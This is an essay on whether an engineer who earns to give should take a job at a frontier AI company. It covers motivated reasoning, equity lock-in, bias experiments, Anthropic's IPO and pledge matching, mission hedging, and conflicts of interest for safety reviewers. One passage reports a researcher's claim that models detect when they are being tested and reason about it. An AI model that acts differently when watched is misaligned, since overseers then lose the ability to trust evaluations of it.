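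She might also stop giving at the trading firm, but her work there would not speed up AI. She may be more likely to stop at the AI company, because she gives in order to make AI safer, and a job that makes her less afraid of AI also weakens her reason to give. If the yearly chance of stopping were 5% at the trading firm and 10% at the AI company, her expected donations over ten years would be about $2.8 million from the trading job and $2.9 million from the AI job. The AI job's advantage would shrink from $1 million to about $120,000. These rates are invented, but a fairly small difference between them is enough to decide which job is better.

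### When the work starts to look safe

One of the eleven anonymous experts who answered 80,000 Hours had noticed that people at companies that do capabilities work tend to "have or develop" the view that making AI safe will be fairly easy. The expert guessed that much of this comes from motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for what they already want to believe, and from pressure to think like their colleagues.

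Another of the experts described how this might happen to someone who joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn about machine learning. She makes friends with AI researchers and comes to admire what the systems can do. Eventually she accepts one reason or another for thinking the risk is overblown, though none of the arguments she heard would have convinced her when she started.

This evidence is thin. The first expert reported an impression and guessed at its cause, and the second described something that would be unsurprising, not a case they knew of. The words "have or develop" also cover both selection and changes of mind. Selection occurs because people who think AI safety is easy are more likely to apply to these companies, and people who become frightened are more likely to leave. For example, a company might hire 100 people, half of them worried about AI. If 20% of the worried ones and 5%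 of the others leave each year, only 37% of those who remain after three years will be worried, even if nobody changes their mind. A visitor could easily and wrongly conclude that working there makes people complacent.

Companies may also hire people who already agree with them. According to Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, relaying Washington Post reporting, even candidates for administrative jobs at Anthropic have a culture interview, and one applicant had to read essays by Dario Amodei beforehand. This is mostly evidence of selection, though a staff chosen for agreement would probably also put more pressure on a newcomer who disagreed. To distinguish selection from the job's influence, researchers would have to ask the same people for their views when they joined and again some years later, and compare them with similar people who had turned the job down.

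Some insiders haven't become optimistic. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* adds that Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, unless regulation gets stronger or the companies slow down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70%. Hubinger and Williams both work on safety, so they may not be typical insiders.

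Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces Coxon's explanation of why people carry on. He thinks many people at OpenAI haven't really taken in the risks, while those at Anthropic understand them well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first.

If he is right about Anthropic, our engineer could work there for years and still put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, as she did when she applied, but come to believe that her company has to win. That belief would remove her objection to capabilities work as completely as optimism would. The change would be harder to notice, because she would give the same answer as before to anyone who asked how worried she was.

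The company she joins may change too. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community. It now has more than 5,000 employees, so someone who joins because of what she heard about the early years may work with rather different people.

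### When she stays although she thinks the work is harmful

Employees who leave a frontier AI company give up their unvested equity. 80,000 Hours says that some therefore stay longer than they think they should, an effect known as "golden handcuffs".

Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, cites a New York Times estimate that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million of stock once it vests.

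I suspect this often matters more to someone who plans to give the money away. An ordinary employee who leaves early loses her own money, and may decide that she already has enough. Our engineer would be giving up money meant for AI safety, so staying can feel like a duty. If $66 million vested evenly over four years, she could give $16.5 million a year. By the earlier arithmetic, a year's donations would outweigh 50 minutes of acceleration if a year's delay is worth less than about $170 billion.

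That could be the right answer, since $16.5 million pays for a lot of safety research. But if she would reach the same answer almost whatever she learned about her employer, the decision no longer depends much on her judgement. She can also always find a reason to wait a little longer. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and nine days later Nolan reported that its value had slipped closer to $1 trillion. An employee who had meant to leave after the listing could decide to wait for the price to recover.

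It is hard to tell how many people stay for this reason. According to IBTimes UK, Andrew Benson of Hill.com, which tracks shares in private companies, said that very few of Anthropic's staff had left and that they understood what they would give up by leaving. That is one observer's opinion, and low turnover could also mean that staff like working there.

#### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used the threat of losing equity to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper's Vox report *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) revealed that people who refused to sign could lose even equity that had already vested. Those who signed were also barred from saying that the agreements existed. OpenAI ended the practice after a public outcry, and Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

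Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, had refused to sign. Kevin Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* that Kokotajlo's equity was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned.

A donor in his position would have had a harder choice, because she could fund AI safety only by agreeing not to say publicly what she had seen, and if she kept her freedom to speak she might have nothing to give. The agreements also distorted the advice available to people considering joining OpenAI, since some of the former employees they asked could neither criticise the company nor reveal that they had agreed not to.

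#### Coxon's departure

Coxon left Anthropic after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees' equity there only starts to vest after six months, so he left with none. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected that pressure to race would make it cut corners.

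Coxon's case shows that a person can spend three years doing capabilities work and then give up a large sum over its dangers, but it doesn't show that people can rely on doing so. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he had worried about AI since reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school. A friend tried to persuade him to stop working on pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world. He carried on, assuming that governments would coordinate to slow AI development if necessary.

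Coxon moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and switched from training models to safety research only a week before he resigned, according to The Free Press Journal. So he had held the worry for years but kept finding reasons not to act on it yet. Our engineer might do the same. People who never resign don't appear in the newspapers, so we can't judge from stories like his how common they are.

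### What the experiments show

Psychologists and economists have tested some of these mechanisms on people who don't work at AI companies. In the best-known experiment on whether an industry corrupts its workers, *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss could earn them $20. Beforehand, half of them answered questions about their jobs and half answered questions about other things, such as how much television they watched. The bankers asked about other things reported winning 51.6% of their tosses, close to the 50% expected from honest reports. Those asked about their jobs reported winning 58.2%.

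Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region and found no significant effect. The first bank may have had an unusual culture, or the original result may have been a fluke. In either case, the experiment measured small lies told for money a few minutes after a reminder of work, so it provides little evidence about whether years at a company change what someone sincerely believes.

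An experiment based on a lawsuit comes closer. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a real case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They tried to agree on a settlement, and each guessed what the judge had awarded, with a small bonus for a close guess.

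When people learned their role before reading the file, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,500 higher than the drivers'. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $6,900. They failed to settle in 28% of cases when they knew their role first, and in 6% when they didn't.

Roles were assigned at random, so selection can't explain the gap. Having a stake in one answer changed how participants interpreted the same pages, even though a more accurate guess would have earned them money. A new employee who reads her company's safety plans is in a similar position, with far more at stake. But the participants had no colleagues and spent only a short time on the task, so we can't infer from the experiment how large the effect would be after three years in a job. Our engineer should study the arguments about AI risk and write down her view before she applies, because she will have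 a stake in the answer once she is an employee.

Fear may bias people more than greed does. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Jan Engelmann, Maël Lebreton and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments in which 1,714 participants had to identify patterns. Participants were worse at recognising patterns that meant they might get an electric shock or lose money, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. They showed no such bias when the patterns meant they might win money.

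The evidence about AI risk is very ambiguous, and the feared outcome is much worse than an electric shock, so people who think about it every day may well be tempted to underestimate the danger. But this could affect safety researchers at nonprofits just as much, so it doesn't explain why employees of AI companies in particular would be optimistic. The result for winning money also counts somewhat against the idea that high pay alone causes wishful thinking.

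Giving itself may also make people less careful. In moral licensing, someone who has done a good deed feels freer to do a bad one. Our engineer might give away $450,000 in December and feel less need in January to object when her team skips a test. Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, concluded that publication bias had exaggerated the effect. Their corrected estimates ranged from about zero to 0.18, depending on the method.

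In a typical moral licensing experiment, people remember or do something good and then make a minor choice soon afterwards. These experiments therefore don't justify confidence that the effect exists for large yearly donations, and I would give them much less weight than the lawsuit study.

### Telling a value shift from a discovery

People who work at AI companies learn things that outsiders don't know. They see new models before the public does and can find out how seriously managers take a failed test. 80,000 Hours points out that colleagues may also improve someone's beliefs by giving her good arguments. If our engineer treated every reassuring thought as a sign that the job had corrupted her, she could never learn that she had been wrong.

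She can, however, work out in advance how much a change of mind should count. Suppose she starts out thinking the danger is equally likely to be large or small. She expects three years at the company to have an 80% chance of making her less worried if the danger is small, and a 60% chance if it is large, because her colleagues and her pay would still influence her. If she later worries less, she should raise the probability that the danger is small only from 50% to 57%. If, despite their influence, she doesn't worry less, she should raise the probability that it is large from 50% to 67%.

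(These numbers are also invented.) She learns little from a change that she expected to happen anyway. This is also a reason to take people like Coxon fairly seriously, since they reached a conclusion that cost them money.

In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Ivan Vendrov (2026) describes how he came to join Anthropic, where he had a junior role in 2022 and 2023. After his interviews, he told one of the co-founders that the government wouldn't do anything about AI until it was far too late. The co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks this was when he decided to take the job. He was writing from memory, and what the co-founder told him may well have been true. But Vendrov couldn't check it, and the confidence of an impressive person he liked seems to have persuaded him.

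By contrast, Coxon told Mills that models now detect when someone is testing them and reason about it. Other researchers can look for this in other models. If our engineer's new belief rests on evidence like this, she can show it to people outside the company and see whether they change their minds too. They probably won't if her belief rests on trust in her managers.

This test has a gap, because some of the best evidence inside a company is confidential, and she may have seen excellent results that she can't describe to anyone. She could then ask whether such results would have reassured her before she joined, which is much easier to answer if she wrote down beforehand what would reassure her. It would also be a bad sign if everything she had learned since joining favoured her employer.

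### Binding the money

A public pledge makes it embarrassing to stop giving, but it works best when somebody checks, and few people will ask a colleague what she did with her salary. Who asks for the pledge also matters. Vendrov recalls that a recruiter at Anthropic asked whether he would like to pledge two thirds of his equity, and added that all the co-founders had. Anthropic also matches some of the shares its employees pledge. Such a scheme may well increase giving, but it also involves the company in an employee's moral decisions, and she may find it harder to criticise an organisation that has helped her be generous.

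An irrevocable gift is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. If she put her shares into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which she recommends grants, she could never take them back. But she can't give her unvested shares, which still belong to the company. And if she lets the fund keep the stock, she still has a reason to want its price to rise.

Jay Bailey tried to deal with the temptation in advance. He was considering joining the safety team of a frontier AI company to reduce the risk of extinction. He thought the pay would affect him less than it would affect most people, but suspected that most safety researchers who join these companies think the same about themselves. So he promised himself and several people close to him that if he took such a job, he would donate everything he earned above what a less lucrative job elsewhere would have paid. He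 also gave anyone who meets him permission to ask, even in front of others, whether he was keeping the promise.

At the time he was applying for several jobs, including one at a frontier company. Almost immediately he became much less interested in that job, although he had no offer yet and already lived well below his means. He had not noticed the money influencing him before, and says he still notices it only when he compares the two situations. He now recommends the same commitment to anyone considering joining a frontier company to reduce extinction risk.

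This is one man's account of his own feelings, and he may have been looking for the effect, but it is still instructive. Someone who feels indifferent to money can run the same test in an afternoon, before signing anything. Bailey usually advises people against giving away everything above some threshold, because it removes their incentive to earn more. At a frontier AI company, he thinks removing that incentive is the reason to do it.

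Bailey's commitment does less for our engineer. She has in effect already made it, since she plans to give away everything above $150,000, but she is still taking the job for the money, which she wants for AI safety instead of for herself. If she came to think that the work did more harm than her gifts did good, she would have to give up a plan she is proud of and the gratitude of the people she funds. Those are reasons to avoid that conclusion, and giving away more money doesn't remove them.

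Her pledge also doesn't stop her beliefs from changing. She could keep it for ten years and give away all $4.5 million, yet come to think in the third year that AI is fairly safe. She might then start giving to malaria nets instead, as her donor-advised fund allows, and move to a team where she speeds up AI by 200 minutes a year instead of 50. She would have kept her promise, but the plan that justified the job would have failed.

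She could prevent part of this by promising the money to AI safety in particular. But she could still change teams, and if she changed her mind for good reasons, she would have to keep funding work that she correctly believed to be useless. The stricter her promise, the less flexibility she would have, and flexibility was one of MacAskill's original reasons for preferring money to direct work.

### Protecting her judgement

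80,000 Hours recommends keeping friends outside the company. The expert who described how a newcomer might stop worrying wanted some of those friends to be people who worry about AI risk. Such friends can notice a change too gradual for the worker to see, but they can't make her listen, as Coxon's friend found out. She also may not be able to tell them the facts they would need to judge her reasons.

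80,000 Hours also warns against talking only to people whose incomes depend on the company's success. Someone who is earning to give can easily end up in this situation without noticing. If our engineer funds safety researchers, they are probably the friends who worry most about AI, and her donations now give them a reason to want her to stay. At least one person she relies on for criticism should be someone she has never given money to.

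Written conditions for quitting would be harder to ignore than a friend if they were specific enough. "I will leave if the company becomes reckless" is nearly useless, because an employee with unvested shares will be deciding what counts as reckless. "I will leave if the company releases a model after it fails a safety test the company promised to apply" is better, though the company could change the test. Coxon could have turned his assumption about governments into a condition with a date, such as "I will stop training models if governments haven't agreed to slow AI down by the end of 2025." He might still have ignored it, but he would have known he was doing so.

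She could give the list to a friend and let the friend decide whether a condition has been met. But no list will cover everything, and someone who has written down five reasons to leave may treat everything else as permitted, including things that would have horrified her when she wrote the list.

Employers can try something similar. Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. The question is a good one to ask oneself, but it is a weaker test in an interview, because most people can guess the right answer and candidates have no stock to lose yet.

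She also has to be able to afford to leave. An expert who was otherwise relaxed about capabilities work told 80,000 Hours that people in these jobs should keep asking whether they could switch to something more clearly good, and whether their recent decisions have made that harder. For someone who gives away three quarters of her pay, this is a reason to build up some savings before making the largest gifts, even though delaying them has drawbacks.

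Taking the job for a six-month trial and then deciding again from scratch looks like the most cautious option. The harm would be small, speeding up AI by about 25 minutes. The date of the decision matters, because unvested shares are most tempting just before they vest. Coxon left two months before he would have received his first shares. Someone who doubts that she could do the same should schedule the decision for just after a vesting date, when the next payment is furthest away.

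But six months is probably too short to reveal the change she should fear most. She will learn whether she likes her colleagues, and according to the expert who thought insiders drift towards optimism, liking them is how the drift starts. That expert was most enthusiastic about safety researchers who spend part of their careers inside AI companies and part outside, which gives them time to find out which of their new beliefs they still hold after leaving. Moving in and out suits someone who wants to learn about AI better than someone who wants to donate, because our engineer would lose her unvested shares each time she left.

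## Employees of frontier AI companies as donors

Our engineer would give away salary, but the largest gifts from AI employees come from equity, which can be worth many times their pay if the company does well. Most of the published figures are about Anthropic, which had to publish a prospectus before it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

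Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. They fell to $83 the next day and closed at about $88, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wipes Out Post-IPO Spike* (2026).

Estimates of Anthropic's total value depend on which shares they count. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts the value at the first day's close at about $1.3 trillion for existing shares, or $1.8 trillion including those promised to staff and others. Nolan's figure of about $1 trillion in late November may count only existing shares. If so, the shares had fallen less than a comparison with $1.76 trillion suggests.

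Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company and have pledged to give away 80% of that. KSL values the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, so each $1 change in the share price changes its value by about $1.35 billion. In February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. Canelakes (2026) stresses in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can still change their minds.

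Other staff have also made pledges, and about half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Anthropic gives three shares for every share donated by employees whose offer letters predate 17 May 2024, and one for every share donated by other employees. At $88 a share, a gift of 10,000 shares is worth $880,000. With the match, the total is about $3.5 million for an early employee and $1.8 million for a later one.

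Anthropic said in its prospectus that it had set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* repeats TechCrunch's estimate that the match could be worth about $53 billion and the employees' own pledges about $23 billion. The first figure follows from the prospectus, since 550 million shares at $95 each come to $52 billion. The second is harder to check, but it implies an average match of 2.3 shares for each share given, which would be right if about two thirds of the pledged shares belonged to people with the higher match.

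TechCrunch's total of $156 billion also includes about $80 billion that employees don't control. Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a wholly owned company that might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. The total leaves out the founders' $112 billion.

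| Promise | Rough size | Who decides whether charities get it |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion at $83 a share | The founders, who can withdraw it |
| Employees' pledges | $23 billion at $95 a share | Each employee |
| Company match | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on whether employees give |
| Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion at $95 a share | Anthropic |

Together these come to about 18% of the company, close to the 20% that Anthropic says it has dedicated to the public good.

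Much less has been donated so far. Employees donated shares in August 2026, and Anthropic matched them in October with about 28 million non-voting shares, worth $2 billion at the time and equal to about a twentieth of the number set aside. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports these figures from a footnote to the prospectus. The employees themselves gave between 9 million and 28 million shares, depending on how many donors had the higher match. Even these gifts may not have reached a working charity yet, because donors can leave shares in a donor-advised fund for years.

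Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that staff could sell 10% on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that, they have to set the number of shares, the price and the date of any sale at least 30 days ahead, or 60 for many of them. Someone who pledged shares in 2026 therefore can't know what her gift will be worth.

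The match also costs charities a little. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes it as an expense that shareholders bear without the company paying cash. Anthropic gives newly issued shares, which slightly reduces everyone else's stake in the company. About 14% of the company already belongs to the fund or is covered by the founders' and employees' pledges, so each dollar of matching takes about 14 cents from money already meant for good causes.

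### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI is still private, though it may list in 2027, so its staff can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. Anthropic's staff were in the same position until recently. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a May 2025 buyback that let people with at least two years at the company sell up to a fifth of their shares, for no more than $2 million each. Someone who sold $1 million of stock in that buyback gave up shares that were worth almost $16 million eighteen months later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI has also pledged a large part of its shares to charity, but the company made that decision, not its employees.

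Google DeepMind's staff receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which has been listed for decades. Staff can sell or donate these shares soon after they vest. Alphabet earns a great deal from advertising, so its share price depends less on AI than Anthropic's does and is unlikely to rise as fast.

### What someone who joins now could give

The sums in the news belong mainly to people who joined years ago. Weinberg cited an estimate that $1 million of Anthropic stock options from 2024 would grow to about $66 million. Stock granted when Anthropic is valued at $1.5 trillion would grow by the same factor only if the company became worth about $100 trillion.

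New grants are still large. Protos reports that after June 2026 the board approved about 91 million shares for staff, worth $5.8 billion when granted. That averages $1.1 million for each of 5,300 employees, though the shares are surely distributed very unevenly and vest over several years.

A new employee also gets the lower match. Suppose the engineer's offer is from Anthropic, half of her $600,000 a year is in stock, and she donates all the stock once it vests. If the price stays the same, she gives $300,000 in stock, the company adds $300,000, and she gives another $150,000 in cash. The total is $750,000, compared with $350,000 from the trading firm. The match therefore raises the gap between the two jobs from $100,000 to $400,000 a year, so by the earlier break-even calculation she could prefer the AI job as long as a year's delay is worth less than about $4.2 billion.

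### A gift that grows with the company

Someone who donates from her salary can give the same amount whether her employer releases a model in March or in June, but the size of a gift of equity depends on how investors react to the release date.

Suppose a safety researcher at Anthropic finds a problem that would delay a model by three months, and investors would respond by marking the shares down 10%. The four promises in the table cover about 3 billion shares, so at $88 a share, the delay would reduce their value by about $26 billion. Because the staff promised shares rather than cash, a manager who wanted to release the model anyway could argue, perhaps sincerely, that waiting would cost the world's poorest people more than most charities will ever raise.

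Matching makes the conflict worse for a generous employee. If she plans to donate $3 million of shares with a three-to-one match, a 10% fall in their price costs her charities $1.2 million. A colleague who planned to sell the same shares and spend the money on himself would lose $300,000.

The share price also depends on the progress that many safety donors fear. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) interprets the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The listing that made the gifts possible also paid for more AI development. Anthropic raised about $118 billion before fees from the share sale and a private sale to large companies. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, the company has promised to spend some $900 billion on computing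 power and data centres.

Employees can weaken the link by selling shares as soon as the rules allow and keeping the money in something unrelated to AI until they give it away. They can't do this with unvested shares, which are often the largest part of what they expect to own.

### Holding shares as a hedge

Some people think donors who worry about AI should hold assets that gain value as AI advances, a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, AI companies will probably be worth a lot, and safety work will be urgent. Donors who hold shares in those companies would then have the most money when it is most needed.

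*Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), by the economist Brigitte Roth Tran, models how much a charitable endowment should invest in a company whose activities the charity opposes. If the company earns the most when it does the most harm, the endowment may do more good by holding more of its stock than an ordinary investor would.

An invented example shows why. AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and a dollar spent on safety does three units of good in the fast case and one in the slow case. A donor can hold $1 million in cash, or shares that will be worth $1.6 million in the fast case and $400,000 in the slow case. Either way, she has $1 million on average. But the cash does 2 million units of good on average, and the shares do 2.6 million. In general:

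average good = average good per dollar × average payout + covariance of the two

The covariance measures how much the good per dollar and the payout rise and fall together. It is zero for cash and 0.6 million for these shares.

This is a reason to own Anthropic shares rather than to work there, because anyone has been able to buy the stock since November. Our engineer could take the trading job, put her $350,000 a year into Anthropic shares and donate them later. Buying shares from another investor does little to speed up AI, while capabilities work may do more. The one advantage employees have over her is the donation match.

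The hedge may also fail in practice. One company's shares can fall while AI advances quickly, for example because a rival is winning. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. If a frightening accident led governments to restrict AI, the shares could crash just when safety research was most urgent. Share prices also move for reasons unrelated to AI's dangers. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) attributes some of the pressure on AI stocks to doubts about returns on AI spending and to a change of leadership at the chipmaker Nvidia.

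An employee who needs 60 days' notice to sell may be too late if AI advances as suddenly as some people fear. In the worst case no investment helps, since, as Mowshowitz remarks, Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone.

The biggest problem for Anthropic's staff is that they would all be making the same bet. If most of the money for AI safety depends on Anthropic's share price, safety groups will have plenty when the price is high and very little after a crash. In the example, suppose so many people give in the fast case that another dollar does only half a unit of good. The shares then do 0.6 million units of good on average, compared with 0.75 million for the cash. An employee who sells early and keeps the cash could be one of the few donors still able to pay researchers after a crash.

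### What another dollar buys

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman argued that donors should give before the coming money from AI company employees arrives. He reasoned that if other people will soon give far more to the charities a donor supports, the donor's own dollars will do more good now than next year. He said he would probably make his own donations earlier for this reason.

The size of the effect depends on how quickly extra money becomes less useful. A common rough assumption is that each doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good. Under that assumption, if AI safety had $200 million this year and $2 billion next year, an extra dollar would do ten times as much good this year as next year.

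Someone who joins a frontier company now would donate after the new funding has arrived, because her shares take time to vest. If funding grew tenfold, her $750,000 a year would do only as much good as $75,000 does today, but her work would speed up AI just as much.

Causes differ in how much money they can use. GiveDirectly can hand out far more cash before additional donations do much less good, though it has to prepare. For example, recipients need mobile phones to receive payments, so it raised money to build a supply chain for phones that cost about $15 each. AI safety groups mostly need skilled people, who are much harder to find in large numbers. Our engineer could give to GiveDirectly instead, but then her donations would no longer protect most of the people her job endangers.

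A large increase in donations also strengthens the case for taking the nonprofit job. If safety groups can easily raise money but can't find enough good engineers, the nonprofit that made her an offer would probably rather have her than $350,000 a year, which it could get from someone at Anthropic.

All of this assumes that the money will be donated. KSL quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, says that spending large charitable sums is hard and doesn't happen automatically. Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative says effective altruists have learned not to depend on one funder.

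Kaufman sees one important difference from FTX. Some charities returned grants from FTX's foundation, but nobody would claw back donated shares that employees had earned legitimately, even if the AI industry collapsed. A charity that receives Anthropic stock in 2027 and sells it can therefore keep the proceeds, though hiring people in 2026 because it expects the stock is riskier.

The uncertainty limits Kaufman's argument, because a donor who gives everything now in expectation of billions will have nothing left if the money doesn't come. She could give more than usual this year and keep some back.

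### Whether critics can stay independent

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, which it updated in February 2026, recommends that major AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims. Those reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the update, has said that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviews.

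A nonprofit that gets 40% of its budget from Anthropic's staff could lose much of its funding if it publishes a damaging review of the company, even if it owns no Anthropic shares. Its director might edit the report with an eye to which paragraphs next year's donors will dislike, without any donor making a threat. If the nonprofit accepts gifts of Anthropic stock and keeps them, it also has a direct financial interest in the company.

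Groups that want to stop AI development worry instead that they will get no funding. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient is the largest funder in this area, and its main backers, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. They moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, but money they have set aside for charity may still depend on Anthropic's success. The accusation is hard to test from outside, because a funder who sincerely thought a pause was a bad idea would also turn Elmore down.

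The people who write about this problem also have ties to disclose. Transformer, which reported Elmore's accusation, discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. 80,000 Hours discloses the same, and adds that Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. These ties don't show that their advice is wrong, but they give an engineer deciding whether to work at Anthropic a reason to also ask someone without such ties.

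On the other hand, employees can disagree with their employer, as Hubinger did when he publicly said that Coxon was right. Someone who fears her own company may be especially keen to fund people who will check it. TechCrunch's account suggests that staff can choose which causes to support. If those causes can include Anthropic's critics, the company would add $3 million to an early employee's $1 million gift to one of them.

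Donors can protect the groups they fund by giving several years' money at once with no conditions, so that a group that publishes an unwelcome report won't lose their funding for some time. They can also give through a pooled fund that doesn't tell recipients who the donors are. A group can limit how much of its budget comes from any one company's staff, though this is hard to stick to when almost all the new money comes from the same source.

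### Three people with shares

A safety researcher, a capabilities engineer and a former employee may each give away the same number of shares. Suppose each gives $1 million.

If the safety researcher's work makes AI safer, it would be worth doing even if she didn't donate the $1 million. But her shares could bias her judgement, since she may have to tell the company that a model is too dangerous to release, and the shares would fall if it listened. She could ask a colleague to review her conclusions, but a colleague at Anthropic probably owns shares too, so someone outside the company would be a better check.

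The capabilities engineer relies on her $1 million to make up for harm, so every discount applies to her in full: she may stop giving, each additional dollar does less good, her shares might crash, and she could have given some of the money from a harmless job. If the discounts cut the good done by both women's gifts by 90%, the safety researcher has still done useful work, but the engineer may have done more harm than good.

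The former employee no longer speeds up AI. Keeping her shares doesn't add to any harm her work did, and selling them to another investor doesn't undo it, so she can decide what to do with them purely on where the money would do most good. She may be freer to criticise the company than people who still work there, but she still gets richer if it does well. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may worry about applicants who hold a stake in a former employer. If she wants to work for one of them, she could give the shares away first.

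Coxon is in roughly this position, since he still had equity in OpenAI after he left. On the day Anthropic listed, he joined a protest outside its headquarters and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Such a ban would probably lower the value of his OpenAI shares, which is some reason to think he is sincere.

His position also shows why a large fortune in vested shares is seldom a reason to stay. An engineer with $20 million of vested stock keeps it if she resigns. If staying another year would let her give an extra $750,000, it would raise her total giving by less than 4%. Her reason to stay is the unvested shares she would lose by leaving.

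Someone who earns to give from trading or ordinary software work has less to donate than an employee of a frontier AI company. Our engineer would give $350,000 a year from the trading firm, and a software engineer who earned $300,000 and lived on the same $150,000 could give $150,000. But their money is independent of the AI companies, provided their employers don't have large investments in AI. When most new donations come from Anthropic's staff, a safety reviewer may do more good with $350,000 from a trader than with the $750,000 our engineer might give from inside Anthropic, because it can spend the trader's money without anyone doubting its findings. The trader's gift could also do more good at campaign groups that AI employees are unlikely to fund.

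### Which roles 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours divides jobs at frontier AI companies mainly by what the person does all day, and mentions donations only in passing.

| Kind of role | Advice |
|---|---|
| Safety research and engineering, including work on how models function inside and how they could cause harm | Often a very good option |
| Information security, such as preventing the theft of models | Often a very good option, probably even at an irresponsible company |
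| Governance research, and policies for releasing models safely | Often a very good option, but watch for conflicts of interest |
| Operations work that directly supports a safety team | Often helpful |
| Making models more capable | Avoid, unless you trust the company a great deal |
| Product, marketing, communications, sales, fundraising, HR and general operations | Avoid, unless you trust the company a great deal |

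The first four kinds of work make up only a small part of what these companies do. How responsible the company is matters much more for the last two. In August 2024, the guide reported that the website AI Lab Watch ranked Anthropic highest on avoiding extreme risks, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That ranking is now too old to rely on. The guide's more lasting suggestion is to judge a company by its spending and the agreements it signs, and to discount what its staff say, because it hired them partly for believing in it.

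A safe role can also change. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that, during hiring, encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles. An employee may also find that her team has drifted from studying dangers to improving the product. If she took the job for its direct effect, she should then reconsider it, even if she donates.

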